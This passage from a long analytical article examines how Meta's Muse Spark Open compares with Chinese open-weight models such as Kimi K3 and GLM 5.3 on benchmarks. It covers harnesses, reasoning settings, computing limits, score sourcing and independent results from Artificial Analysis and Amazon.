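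On the other hand, Terminal-Bench 2.1 was the natural choice for a comparison with Kimi K3, because Moonshot had used it too. *Kimi K3实测*, by the Chinese technology commentator 老编聊科技 (2026), reviews the results Moonshot published at the model's launch in July. Of the tests it names, only Terminal-Bench 2.1 also appears in the coverage of Meta's five. The others include Program Bench and SWE Marathon for programming, BrowseComp for web browsing and SpreadsheetBench 2 for spreadsheets, and Kimi K3 came first on all four. On Terminal-Bench it finished half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's list therefore resembles Meta's, with several wins on tests that rivals were not using and a well-known test where the model narrowly missed first place. Z.ai also publishes a Terminal-Bench score for its models, as Aleinikov notes, so that test is the closest the three companies have to a shared benchmark.

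Scores from different companies may not be comparable even when the tests share a name. Moonshot ranked Kimi K3 first on Automation Bench with 30.8, in results that included GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's September table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 46.7 on AutomationBench. The two companies evidently used different versions or ran the test differently, so a reader who combined their tables would wrongly conclude that Kimi K3 was far behind.

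The coverage of Meta's October table does not mention an MRCR score, which may matter more to a buyer than the choice between one coding test and another. MRCR tests whether a model can find one particular passage among eight similar ones in a very long text. PyTorch says that the open model's 1-million-token context window lets it handle an entire software project without breaking the task into pieces. Meta published MRCR results for other Muse Spark models in July and September. For texts of between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 55.5 in September and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 98.1. If the open model performs like version 1.2, it can accept a text of that length but is much less reliable than version 1.3 at finding things in it. It may do better, because PyTorch also says that it shares its base with version 1.3. An MRCR score for the open model would show which version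 it more closely matches.

Meta's earlier tables also included more information about computer use, the skill of operating a computer through its screen. On OSWorld 2.0, which consists of long tasks involving several desktop programs, version 1.2 fully completed 17.9% of the tasks, against 31.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5. PyTorch's launch post lists computer use among Muse Spark Open's abilities, but reports of the October results give no score for it.

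Some readers will distrust Meta's results because of Llama 4, its previous family of open models. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using special, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, while the public version did not do as well. Choosing favourable tests is a milder fault, and substituting a special version would be harder to repeat here because anyone with enough hardware can download Muse Spark Open and run the same tests on the same weights.

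Meta's choice of tests probably did help it, but mainly by increasing its number of wins. Without MCP-Atlas, Muse Spark Open's only first place among the five tests would be on JobBench, where it leads by a quarter of a task. It trails on coding tests that Meta had used since at least July, and Meta had no reason to choose those tests to impress readers.

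## How the scores were produced and why they differ from the Chinese developers' own

Kimi K3 has at least two published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Moonshot reported 88.3 in its July 2026 launch results, according to 老编聊科技, while Meta's October table lists 85.0. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, which is 11.9 points behind Moonshot's figure and 8.6 behind Meta's. Meta's published rule for choosing rivals' scores required it to use Moonshot's figure.

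### How one model can get several scores

The most obvious cause is the harness. For Terminal-Bench, Meta has used one that gives the model a single tool, the command line. A commercial coding agent such as Meta's Muse Code or Anthropic's Claude Code may also offer special tools for editing files, pass parts of a job to helper agents, or summarise earlier work when the context window fills up.

Some models are also trained for a particular harness. In a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison quotes, Meta said it had trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with Muse Code so that the model would work best in that harness. One of the methods was rejection sampling, in which a developer has the model attempt many tasks and then trains it on the good attempts. A model trained this way in one harness may do worse in another.

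Reasoning effort is hard to match between companies because their settings have different names. In July, Meta ran each model at its top setting, which was "xhigh" for its own model and GPT-5.5, "max" for Claude Opus 4.8 and "high" for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By September, Meta was comparing Muse Spark 1.3 at max with Muse Spark 1.2 at xhigh on its *Muse Spark* product page, so some of the newer version's improvement may come from longer reasoning.

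When a task has a time limit, the hosting provider's speed can also affect the score. Suppose a task allows 15 minutes and the agent has to write 60,000 tokens to finish it. At 100 tokens a second the agent finishes in 10 minutes, but at 50 a second the same model would need 20 minutes and runs out of time. Meta lists seven companies that host Muse Spark Open, and they may run it at different speeds.

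Providers and hobbyists may also run a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. The company Unsloth publishes such copies of both Muse Spark Open and GLM 5.3. The suggested command in its *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* downloads a 4-bit version of Meta's model, but the one in its *GLM-5.3-GGUF* downloads a version that uses only one to two bits for most parameters. Anyone who compared the two downloads would be testing a GLM 5.3 that is much more heavily compressed than Muse Spark Open.

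Processor and memory limits affect tasks in which the agent has to run a demanding job, such as compiling a large program. A job that can be split evenly across six processor cores could finish in a sixth of the time it would take on one.

The number of attempts matters most when a developer counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

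P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

According to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* (April 2026), Meta scored Terminal-Bench by averaging 15 attempts at each task, which makes the score steadier without raising it. Counting the best of several attempts would raise it, since a model that solves a task 60% of the time would pass it 99% of the time with five tries. Meta did count the best of five attempts on ZeroBench, an image test, because that test's leaderboard does the same.

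Even the grading can vary. In April, Meta rewrote the automatic check for one Terminal-Bench task, sam-cell-seg, because the original failed to install the right software on Meta's machines. The fix was reasonable, but one task out of 89 accounts for 1.1 points, about a third of the difference between the two Kimi K3 scores.

### Where Meta got its rivals' scores

For most tests, Meta's April rule was to report the higher of the rival's published score and the score from Meta's own run. For coding and agent tests, Meta would report the rival's published score and run the test itself only if there was none.

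Meta repeated both rules in July with minor changes. When it launched Muse Spark 1.2 in August, its methodology still prioritized published scores on coding and agent tests, according to the developer site Agentpedia.

Coverage of the October table does not give a source for every score. Aleinikov writes that Meta ran the competing models in its own harness. That fits the coding results but is less likely for the other three tests, because in July Meta took the results for those tests from outside organisations.

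| Test | Source of Muse Spark's score, July | Source of rivals' scores, July | Likely source of rivals' scores, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Meta's run | Their own reports, or Meta's run if there were none | Meta's run |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Meta's run | Their own reports, or Meta's run if there were none | Meta's run |
| GDPval-AA | Artificial Analysis leaderboard | Artificial Analysis leaderboard | Artificial Analysis leaderboard |
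| JobBench | The JobBench team's run | JobBench leaderboard | JobBench team or leaderboard |
| MCP-Atlas | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI |

If the last column is right, Meta had the most control over the two coding tests, and so the best opportunity to tilt the results through its choice of harness, but its model did badly on them. It had much less control over MCP-Atlas and JobBench, where its model came first.

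Readers can easily mistake a company's own run for a leaderboard result. Tenten (2026) rewrote an article about Muse Spark 1.3 after wrongly describing Meta's own comparison as a third-party leaderboard. According to the corrected version, Meta's score of 75.4% for that model on DeepSWE was not on the test's public leaderboard as of 4 September. Its absence does not mean the score is wrong.

### The Chinese developers' own scores

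Aleinikov reports that Z.ai, like Moonshot, gives its model a higher Terminal-Bench score than Meta does. The table below compares the October scores with the developers' own. It also includes Meta's August comparison, published before Z.ai released GLM 5.3.

| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's October table | 76.4 (Open) | 85.0 | 83.9 |
| Each developer's own score | 82.9 (version 1.2, in Muse Code) | 88.3 | Above 83.9 |
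| Meta's August comparison | 82.9 (version 1.2, in Muse Code) | No higher than 82.9 | – |

Muse Spark Open stays behind both Chinese models when the developers' own scores are used. It fails 23.6% of tasks, which is about twice Kimi K3's failure rate by Moonshot's figure (11.7%) and about 1.6 times the rate implied by Meta's table. GLM 5.3 would overtake Kimi K3 only if Z.ai's own score for it were above 88.3, Moonshot's score for Kimi K3.

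That comparison would be fairer if Meta could also use its preferred harness. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 82.9 in Muse Code, and the open model is probably closely related to it. If the open model matched that score, it would trail Moonshot's figure for Kimi K3 by 5.4 points and would still be behind GLM 5.3. It would be about a point ahead of Qwen3.8's 82.0 in Meta's table, though Qwen3.8 might also do better in a harness Alibaba chose.

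The 3.3-point difference between Moonshot's score and Meta's could be partly due to chance. If both companies averaged five attempts at each task, the standard error of the difference would be up to 2.3 points. Two properly conducted runs of the same model could then differ by 3.3 points fairly often.

Luck is less likely to explain the August result. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* reports that each model ran in its own company's agent product, including Kimi Code for Kimi K3, at its maximum reasoning setting. Muse Spark 1.2 came second to Claude Opus 5 on all three coding tests, so Kimi K3 scored no higher than Muse Spark 1.2's 82.9 on Terminal-Bench, at least 5.4 points below the score Moonshot published in July.

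Kimi K3 did even worse on DeepSWE in August. Muse Spark 1.2 came second with 59.3, so Kimi K3 scored no more than that. Meta's October table lists Kimi K3 at 68 on the same version of the test, at least 8.7 points higher than two months earlier. Anyone who saw only the August charts would have concluded that Meta had overtaken Moonshot in coding.

If Aleinikov is right about the October runs, Kimi K3 did better in Meta's harness than when Meta tested it in Kimi Code, Moonshot's own product. That would make it less clear that Meta's harness held the Chinese models back. But Meta may have configured Kimi Code badly in August, or used different providers for the two tests. Meta has also warned in its methodology since April that its tools and instructions may not suit other companies' models.

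### Whether Meta kept its rule

Meta did not use Moonshot's published score of 88.3 for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench. The rule for coding tests called for that score because it was the published one, and the more generous rule would have too because it was the higher one. The same is true of GLM 5.3 if Z.ai had published its score by the time Meta prepared the table.

Meta had already departed from the rule in August. Agentpedia gives the highest Terminal-Bench score on Meta's chart as 86.7, for Claude Opus 5, so the chart left out Moonshot's 88.3 for Kimi K3. Including it would have put Kimi K3 first and Muse Spark 1.2 third. The omission therefore changed the order in favor of Meta's model, while the departure in October did not affect the order.

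A good argument for dropping the rule is that published scores come from different harnesses with different limits, and each company presumably chooses a set-up that suits its model. Running every model in one harness removes that advantage and is closer to a controlled experiment. It also suits open-weight models, since many people who download them will run them in their own harnesses.

A shared harness can still favour one model over another, but there is little sign that this one favoured Meta's. Muse Spark scored 6.5 points lower in October than version 1.2 had in Muse Code, while Kimi K3 scored 3.3 points lower than in Moonshot's own results. The comparison is rough because part of Meta's drop may come from changes to the model, but it gives no reason to think Meta gained by abandoning its rule in October.

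### The dispute over computing limits

In July, Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 set off an argument about whether the company had broken Terminal-Bench's rules. Meta wrote that it had capped resources at six processor cores and 8 GB of memory. On the discussion site Hacker News, GodelNumbering, a self-described former Meta employee, replied that this "disqualifies the results".

The objection is that each Terminal-Bench task has its own limits. By GodelNumbering's count, none of the 89 tasks allows six cores, the most any task allows is four (probably only one does), and only eight tasks allow 8 GB. GodelNumbering added that exceeding either limit means disqualification, and suggested that this was why the model was not on the official leaderboard.

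GodelNumbering's reading is almost certainly correct. Meta's April document says more clearly that each task ran in a container "with 6 CPU cores and 8GB RAM". "Capped" could be read more charitably as an upper limit for Meta's machines, with each task's own limits still in force, but then a six-core cap would have had no effect, because no task allows that many cores.

Extra computing resources can turn a failure into a pass. In one task, the agent must train a small image-recognition network on one core with 2 GB of memory. GodelNumbering says that weaker models often succeed when given more resources, since most of the time is spent waiting for the network to train. In another, the agent must write a program that imitates a type of processor, and early, faulty versions often use up the memory, which ends the task. Running out of time is the most common failure GodelNumbering has seen,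 and more cores directly help with that.

Other commenters doubted that it mattered much. One of them, meric_, cited an Anthropic article on the effects of computing resources and argued that the limits were recommendations and that Anthropic did not follow them strictly either. According to meric_, tripling the resources had made no statistically significant difference to the results.

That evidence does not quite cover Meta's set-up, which gave the image-recognition task well over triple the permitted resources, with six times the cores and four times the memory. GodelNumbering also replied that the article described the problems that had led to version 2.1, which fixed them. The benchmark's makers did repair tasks with inadequate limits in May, so by July there was less need to exceed the limits.

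Another commenter, kommunicate, recalled that some of the original tasks could not be completed within their memory limits, and that even the official solutions failed unless the system could use disk space as extra memory. That was a fair reason to use larger machines in April, when Meta was testing on version 2.0, but a weaker one three months later.

The July score would not qualify for the official leaderboard under the rules as GodelNumbering states them. But "cheating", the commenter's word, is too strong, because Meta did not present the score as a leaderboard entry and had disclosed the same limits in April. The more serious problem was that Meta, under its July rule, compared its own score with scores that rivals had reported from their own set-ups, so the extra cores and memory may have helped only Muse Spark.

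Nobody in the discussion spoke for Meta. The software engineer Osmani, who reviewed the same model, wrote that the benchmarks needed more transparency and that publishing the methodology would dispel most of the scepticism. But this argument began with the published methodology, because GodelNumbering found the limits in Meta's own report.

The dispute matters less for the October table. If Meta ran all the models itself, they presumably all had the same cores and memory. If it kept the July limits, Muse Spark Open scored below all three Chinese models even with more computing power than the benchmark allows.

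### Which model Meta tested

People question which version of a model produced Meta's scores because of Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta submitted an experimental chat version of one Llama 4 model to LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The experimental version ranked second, but the version Meta had released for download was different and performed worse.

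Meta had labelled the submission as experimental. It later admitted using unreleased versions to raise its scores, and Fortune reported that each was fine-tuned for specific tasks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led Meta's generative AI group, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on the test questions.

Developers often have good reasons to keep several versions of a model. In July, Meta used up to three versions of Muse Spark 1.1 in its safety tests: the model alone, one with the filters that protect Meta's public service, and one that had not been trained to refuse requests. Meta labelled each version in its results, as readers of the Llama 4 scores had needed it to do.

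Meta's own materials support Riley and Lambert's view that Muse Spark Open comes from version 1.2. PyTorch describes the model as building on the August release, and the preview image for Meta's announcement has "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights" in its file name.

This is consistent with the open model sharing a base with Muse Spark 1.3. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, so versions 1.2 and 1.3 could share one and differ only in the later stages.

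The open version's extra safety training does not appear to have damaged the model generally, since its scores are not uniformly lower than version 1.2's.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark Open | Difference | Are the scores comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.9 | 76.4 | −6.5 | Same test version, but the harness may differ |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 59.3 (August), 55.0 (September) | 60 | +0.7 or +5.0 | Same test version, but the harness may differ |
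| JobBench | 61.6 | 61.8 | +0.2 | Probably |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1615 | 1401 | −214 | Only if the rating scale stayed the same |

The JobBench scores are nearly identical. On DeepSWE, the open model did at least as well as the closed one. Meta's two DeepSWE scores for version 1.2 differ by 4.3 points. According to Agentpedia, the higher score came from a run in Muse Code. The lower may come from the plainer harness that Meta described in July. If so, the open model's 60 is either a real improvement or a lucky result.

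The GDPval-AA ratings are the least useful of the four because the scale may have moved, and no third model has a reported rating in both of Meta's tables to check this against. Artificial Analysis does revise its other measures; its Intelligence Index gave Kimi K3 57 in July and 44 in October. If the GDPval-AA scale had not moved, a fall of 214 points would mean a serious loss of ability at office work. That is hard to believe, because the result on JobBench, which also tests office work, was level.

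That leaves the drop on Terminal-Bench, which equals about six of the 89 tasks. The simplest explanation is a change of harness, because version 1.2 earned its 82.9 in Muse Code, the harness it had trained with. The safety training could also have lowered the score without making the model less capable. Some Terminal-Bench tasks resemble hacking, such as crack-7z-hash, which requires cracking the password on a compressed file, and a model trained to be more careful might refuse them. Aleinikov says the open model refuses more often than its Chinese rivals. Six refusals could account for the whole drop, and results for individual tasks would show whether the lost points came from security tasks or from across the test.

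## Independent tests by Artificial Analysis and other evaluators

Muse Spark Open scored 39 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at its release. No American open-weight model had previously scored above 26, so the result supports Meta's claim to have the best one. The model scored about the same as Qwen3.8 but below the strongest Chinese models, trailing GLM 5.3 by six points and Kimi K3 by five. Meta's table shows its clearest win on tool use, but in an independent test of tool use it scored well below GLM 5.3.

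### How the index works

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same tests and takes a weighted average of the results. If s is a model's score on a test and w is that test's weight, the index is:

I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights add up to 100%, so a score of 67 on a test with a weight of 10% adds 6.7 points to a model's total.

Version 4.3 of the index, which was current when Meta released the model, contained ten tests. Four covered office work and business software (AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and GDPval-AA), and two covered programming (Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode). The other four covered factual knowledge, reasoning over long documents, research-level physics and very hard academic questions. The index is largely separate evidence from Meta's table because only GDPval-AA appears in both, although Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a later version of a test that Meta used.

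Artificial Analysis also has its own harness for agent tests, called Stirrup. Using one harness for every model avoids discrepancies like Kimi K3's two different scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Artificial Analysis makes no models, so it has no reason to design the harness around a particular one.

Stirrup may still suit some models better than others. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember, a small closed model from Meta, trails Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 by 7.7 points on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 and leads it by 8.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On a separate coding index, where each model runs in its own company's coding agent, Muse Ember leads by nine points. The tasks may also differ, so this is only weak evidence that Meta's models do better in Muse Code, Meta's coding agent.

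The score of 39 is for Muse Spark Open at xhigh effort, while Artificial Analysis usually lists GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 at max. This difference probably does not put Meta's model at a disadvantage, because xhigh was also the top setting Meta reported for Muse Spark 1.2. Even if the open model had a higher setting, it might not gain much, since Muse Ember scores 34 at xhigh and 36 at max.

### The ranking at launch

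| Model | Developer | Index 4.3 | Muse Spark Open's lead or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | 46 | −7 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 45 | −6 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 44 | −5 |
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun (China) | Above 39 | Deficit of unreported size |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group (China) | 41 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba (China) | 40 | −1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 39 | – |
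| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 39 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia (US) | 26 | +13 |

Six Chinese models scored higher, which explains the seventh place in 智东西's headline. Meta's table included three of those six. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest-ranked of the six, was not among the rivals mentioned in coverage of the table.

Some of these gaps are too small to matter. The error in an average depends on the error in each test and on the test's weight:

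SE(I) = √(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + … + wₙ²SEₙ²)

Artificial Analysis has published the weights and task counts for version 5, the next version of the index. If every task is treated as pass or fail and each test is assumed to have the largest possible error, the standard error is about 1.7 points for one model's score and 2.4 points for the gap between two models. If version 4.3 was about as precise, Muse Spark Open's deficits against Qwen3.8 and Ling-3.1-flash could easily be due to chance. It trails GLM 5.3 by about two and a half standard errors and Kimi K3 by about two. The actual standard errors of these gaps should be smaller because all the models attempt the same tasks.

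"Rivals" fairly describes Muse Spark Open's overall standing against Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but not against MiMo-V2.6-Pro or GLM 5.3. Lambert similarly placed the model somewhere above the older GLM 5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The score of 39 came from Artificial Analysis, although one report of the launch attributed it to Meta and said that nobody had confirmed it. Aleinikov credited the firm and linked to its page for the model, and 智东西 took the score from the firm's ranking of open-weight models. The confusion may have arisen because Artificial Analysis has worked with Meta before earlier launches, and a score that appears on launch day can look like the developer's own. The firm writes in *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) that it supported Meta with an evaluation before the release, and its *Muse Glimmer* (2026) mentions early access for benchmarking.

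The gap between Muse Spark Open and other American open-weight models is much wider. On 15 October, the day Meta released the weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the leading US open-weight model, with a score of 26. Muse Spark Open scored 39, which is 50% higher. Its release cut the best American open-weight model's deficit to MiMo-V2.6-Pro from 20 points to seven. By this measure, Meta closed about two thirds of the gap, somewhat more than Lambert's estimate of roughly half.

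Meta's nearest Western competitor was the French company Mistral, which had announced Mistral Large 4 with an index score of 38, according to Lambert, but had not yet released the model's weights.

### Tool use, coding and science

Individual test results are more useful than an average for judging Meta's table, because an average can hide large differences between skills. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) compares Amazon's new open-weight model with Muse Spark Open and several others on individual tests. Amazon ran most of these tests itself but took some scores from independent leaderboards.

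| Test | Source of scores | Muse Spark Open | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Beam | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Independent leaderboard | 49.7 | 62.2 | 73.3 | 48.5 | 45.6 |
| DeepSWE | Amazon | 56.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 | 42.0 | 67.3 |
| AI SWE | Amazon | 28.1 | 44.3 | 58.6 | 26.4 | 51.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Amazon, except GLM 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 35.7 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

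Meta's October comparison did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, or Inkling 2 Small, a newer model from Thinking Machines Lab.

Muse Spark Open trailed GLM 5.3 by 12.5 points on AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index. The test's 657 tasks require an agent to carry out jobs across business software. This is the most surprising result for Meta because the test sounds similar to MCP-Atlas, where Muse Spark Open beat GLM 5.3. The 12.5-point gap has a standard error of at most 2.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

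The scoring rules may explain some of the reversal. AutomationBench-AA gives an agent no credit if it breaks any of the task's rules, even if it finishes the job. Suppose an agent has to send refunds but needs a manager's approval for any above $500. It would score zero if it sent all the refunds, including a $600 one, without that approval. Muse Spark Open could be good at finding the right tool and still lose many points by ignoring such limits.

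The MCP-Atlas result does not show that Muse Spark Open is better than GLM 5.3 at using tools in general. For an agent that updates customer records and sends invoices, AutomationBench-AA is probably a better guide because it more closely resembles that work.

The comparison with Kimi K3 is closer. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Kimi K3 scored 53% on AutomationBench-AA in the summer. If the test has not changed since, Muse Spark Open trails Kimi K3 by about three points, a gap that could be due to chance.

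Amazon's coding results rank the models in the same order as Meta's. On DeepSWE, GLM 5.3 led Muse Spark Open by 7 points in Meta's results and by 12.9 in Amazon's. If Amazon used the same 113 tasks, the 12.9-point gap is about two standard errors, counting one attempt per task. Muse Spark Open scored 3.4 points lower in Amazon's run than in Meta's, and GLM 5.3 scored 2.5 points higher, but either difference could be due to chance.

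The gap is even larger on AI SWE, a set of real software tasks from Amazon's businesses, where GLM 5.3 completed 44.3% of the tasks and Muse Spark Open completed 28.1%. Amazon kept these tasks out of its training data, and other developers are unlikely to have seen them.

Amazon's scores are not independent, because Amazon was promoting Ergo, a competing American model, and would benefit if Meta's did badly. But Amazon had no obvious reason to help Z.ai, whose GLM 5.3 also competes with Ergo. Amazon's methods also look reasonable on Terminal-Bench-Science, which Artificial Analysis runs too. Amazon's scores on that test for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro are each a few points higher than Artificial Analysis's, so Amazon did not mark its competitors down there.

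In Terminal-Bench-Science, agents carry out scientific research at a command line, and nearly all open-weight models do badly. If each of the 70 tasks was attempted three times, Muse Spark Open's score of 1.0% would mean two successes in 210 attempts, and GLM 5.3's 5.7% would mean 12. Both scores are so low that the test mainly shows that neither model is ready for this kind of work.

Meta reports a score of 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The closest independent comparison would be a result for Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Artificial Analysis runs three times per model. The overall index score of 39 is not a substitute, because most of the index covers other skills. However, two developers with opposite interests in how Muse Spark Open performs both found it behind GLM 5.3 on DeepSWE, which makes the coding deficit one of the better-supported findings about the model.

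### Why scores from different versions cannot be compared

Artificial Analysis changes the index when its tests become too easy for the best models. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, gave more weight to tests with hidden questions, and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which the best models' scores no longer differed much. Three days later, version 4.3 replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*.

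Replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers nearly every model's score. If a model scores 95 on a test that makes up 10% of the index and 45 on its replacement, its index score falls by five points even though the model has not changed.

| Model | July | August | Mid-October (version 4.3) | 27 October (version 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 60 | 44 | No higher than 32 |
| GLM 5.3 | – | 60 | 45 | 32 |
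| Muse Spark 1.2 | – | 57 | About 40 | – |
| Muse Spark Open | – | – | 39 | Probably no higher than 32 |

Kimi K3 scored 57 points in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 tied at 60 in August. The older GLM 5.2 also rose over the same period, from 51 to 53, which suggests that the scale had changed. Between August and mid-October, Kimi K3 lost 16 points and GLM 5.3 lost 15.

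Comparing scores from different versions of the tests can be badly misleading. Muse Spark Open's 39 and Kimi K3's 60 suggest that Meta was 21 points behind, but the gap on the same tests was five points. Comparing that 39 with Muse Spark 1.2's 57 could suggest that Meta's safety training lowered the open version's score by 18 points, but Lambert puts the real difference at about one point.

Comparing scores across versions can also make Muse Spark Open look better than it is. Its 39 is higher than the 36 Muse Ember scored in November, but Muse Ember's score is on version 5, on which the best released open-weight model scored only 32 when that version came out. On AutomationBench-AA, which is in both versions, Muse Ember scored 68.1% and Muse Spark Open 49.7%.

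### Version 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, 12 days after Meta's release. The new version has nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The task counts below come from the firm's description of its methods.

| Test | Content | Tasks | Weight | Private questions or answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Jobs across business software | 657 | 5% | Yes |
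| GDP.pdf | Questions about long PDF documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 66 | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research at a command line | 70 | 15% | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge, and avoiding false answers | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
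| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

Private tests now make up 60% of version 5 of the index, so it is harder to game than the tests in Meta's table, some of which have public tasks.

FrontierCode 2.0 is the most important change for judging Meta's coding claims because it comes closer than DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench to measuring what a software team needs. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built it from tasks in real open-source projects. It measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's code. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero, even if the rest of the code is good.

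GLM 5.3 and the newer 1017 edition of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led the open-weight models at 32. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, led overall with 58. On FrontierCode 2.0, the 1017 edition was the best open-weight model at 28%, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Artificial Analysis did not mention Muse Spark Open in its announcement, but it probably included the model in those results, having tested it less than two weeks earlier. If so, the results imply that Muse Spark Open scored no more than 32 overall and no more than 28% on FrontierCode 2.0. It may well have scored lower. If it kept 71% of its version 4.3 score, as GLM 5.3 did, its overall score would be about 28.

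Two of the individual results also suggest that Muse Spark Open stayed behind GLM 5.3. Under the index's version 5 weights, its 12.5-point deficit on AutomationBench-AA puts it 0.6 index points behind, and its 4.7-point deficit on Terminal-Bench-Science adds another 0.7. It would have to do better than GLM 5.3 on the remaining seven tests, taken together, to make up those 1.3 points.

Version 5 widened the gap between open and closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet released, scored 46, which put it 12 points behind the leader, compared with three on version 4.3. Harder questions seem to matter at least as much as private ones. Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private, so the results do not fit well with the explanation that open-weight developers had trained their models on public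 tests and did worse on private ones.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results also show how much two coding tests can differ. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, open or closed. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scored no higher than 28%, the top open-weight score, which belonged to the new DeepSeek edition. A model can excel at command-line tasks and still write changes that a project's maintainers would reject. Muse Spark Open's deficits on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE therefore do not establish how it would compare with Chinese models on FrontierCode.

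### Newer models and the US title

Meta's comparison with Kimi K3 was soon out of date. On 23 October, eight days after Meta's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had entered its index in fourth place and would lead the open-weight models once Moonshot released its weights, which it did on 4 November. In Amazon's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Muse Spark Open by 21.3 points on DeepSWE and 30.5 points on AI SWE.

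The Intelligence Index changes between versions, which makes it a poor guide to progress over several months. Artificial Analysis therefore launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 to place old and new models on one continuous scale. Raschka (2026) used it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to measure the lag between open and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first closed model that had matched its score and counted the time since the closed model became publicly available.

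| Model | Progress Index, 3 December | Days behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | 323 | 177 |

The best Chinese open-weight model was thus about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one about six. Raschka does not count results that companies may have reached earlier with unreleased models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar lag, with open-weight models trailing closed ones by about four months on average on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI. That estimate dates from September, before Muse Spark Open came out.

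Muse Spark Open is no longer the top American open-weight model. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), and Raschka ranks it first. Ergo scored 70.0 on AutomationBench-AA, more than 20 points above Muse Spark Open on the same independent leaderboard. Ergo is larger, with 1.1 trillion total parameters to Muse Spark Open's 816 billion, but the difference in size is proportionally smaller than the difference in scores.

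EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo also led the American open-weight models on the Agent Arena Index, which covers coding and multi-step work. Ergo came fourth among all open models. Inkling 2 Small was only four points behind it, so the lead among US models is smaller there than on AutomationBench-AA.

Meta's claim that Muse Spark Open was the most capable US open-weight model "to date" was accurate when the company made it. The model remained the most capable overall for at most 47 days. It may have lost the lead in coding sooner, because Inkling 2 Small beat it by 10.7 points on DeepSWE and 23.2 on AI SWE in Amazon's tests. Muse Spark Open still led Reflection's Beam on both coding tests and AutomationBench-AA, though only by a point or two on AI SWE and AutomationBench-AA.

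## Cost, speed and experience in use

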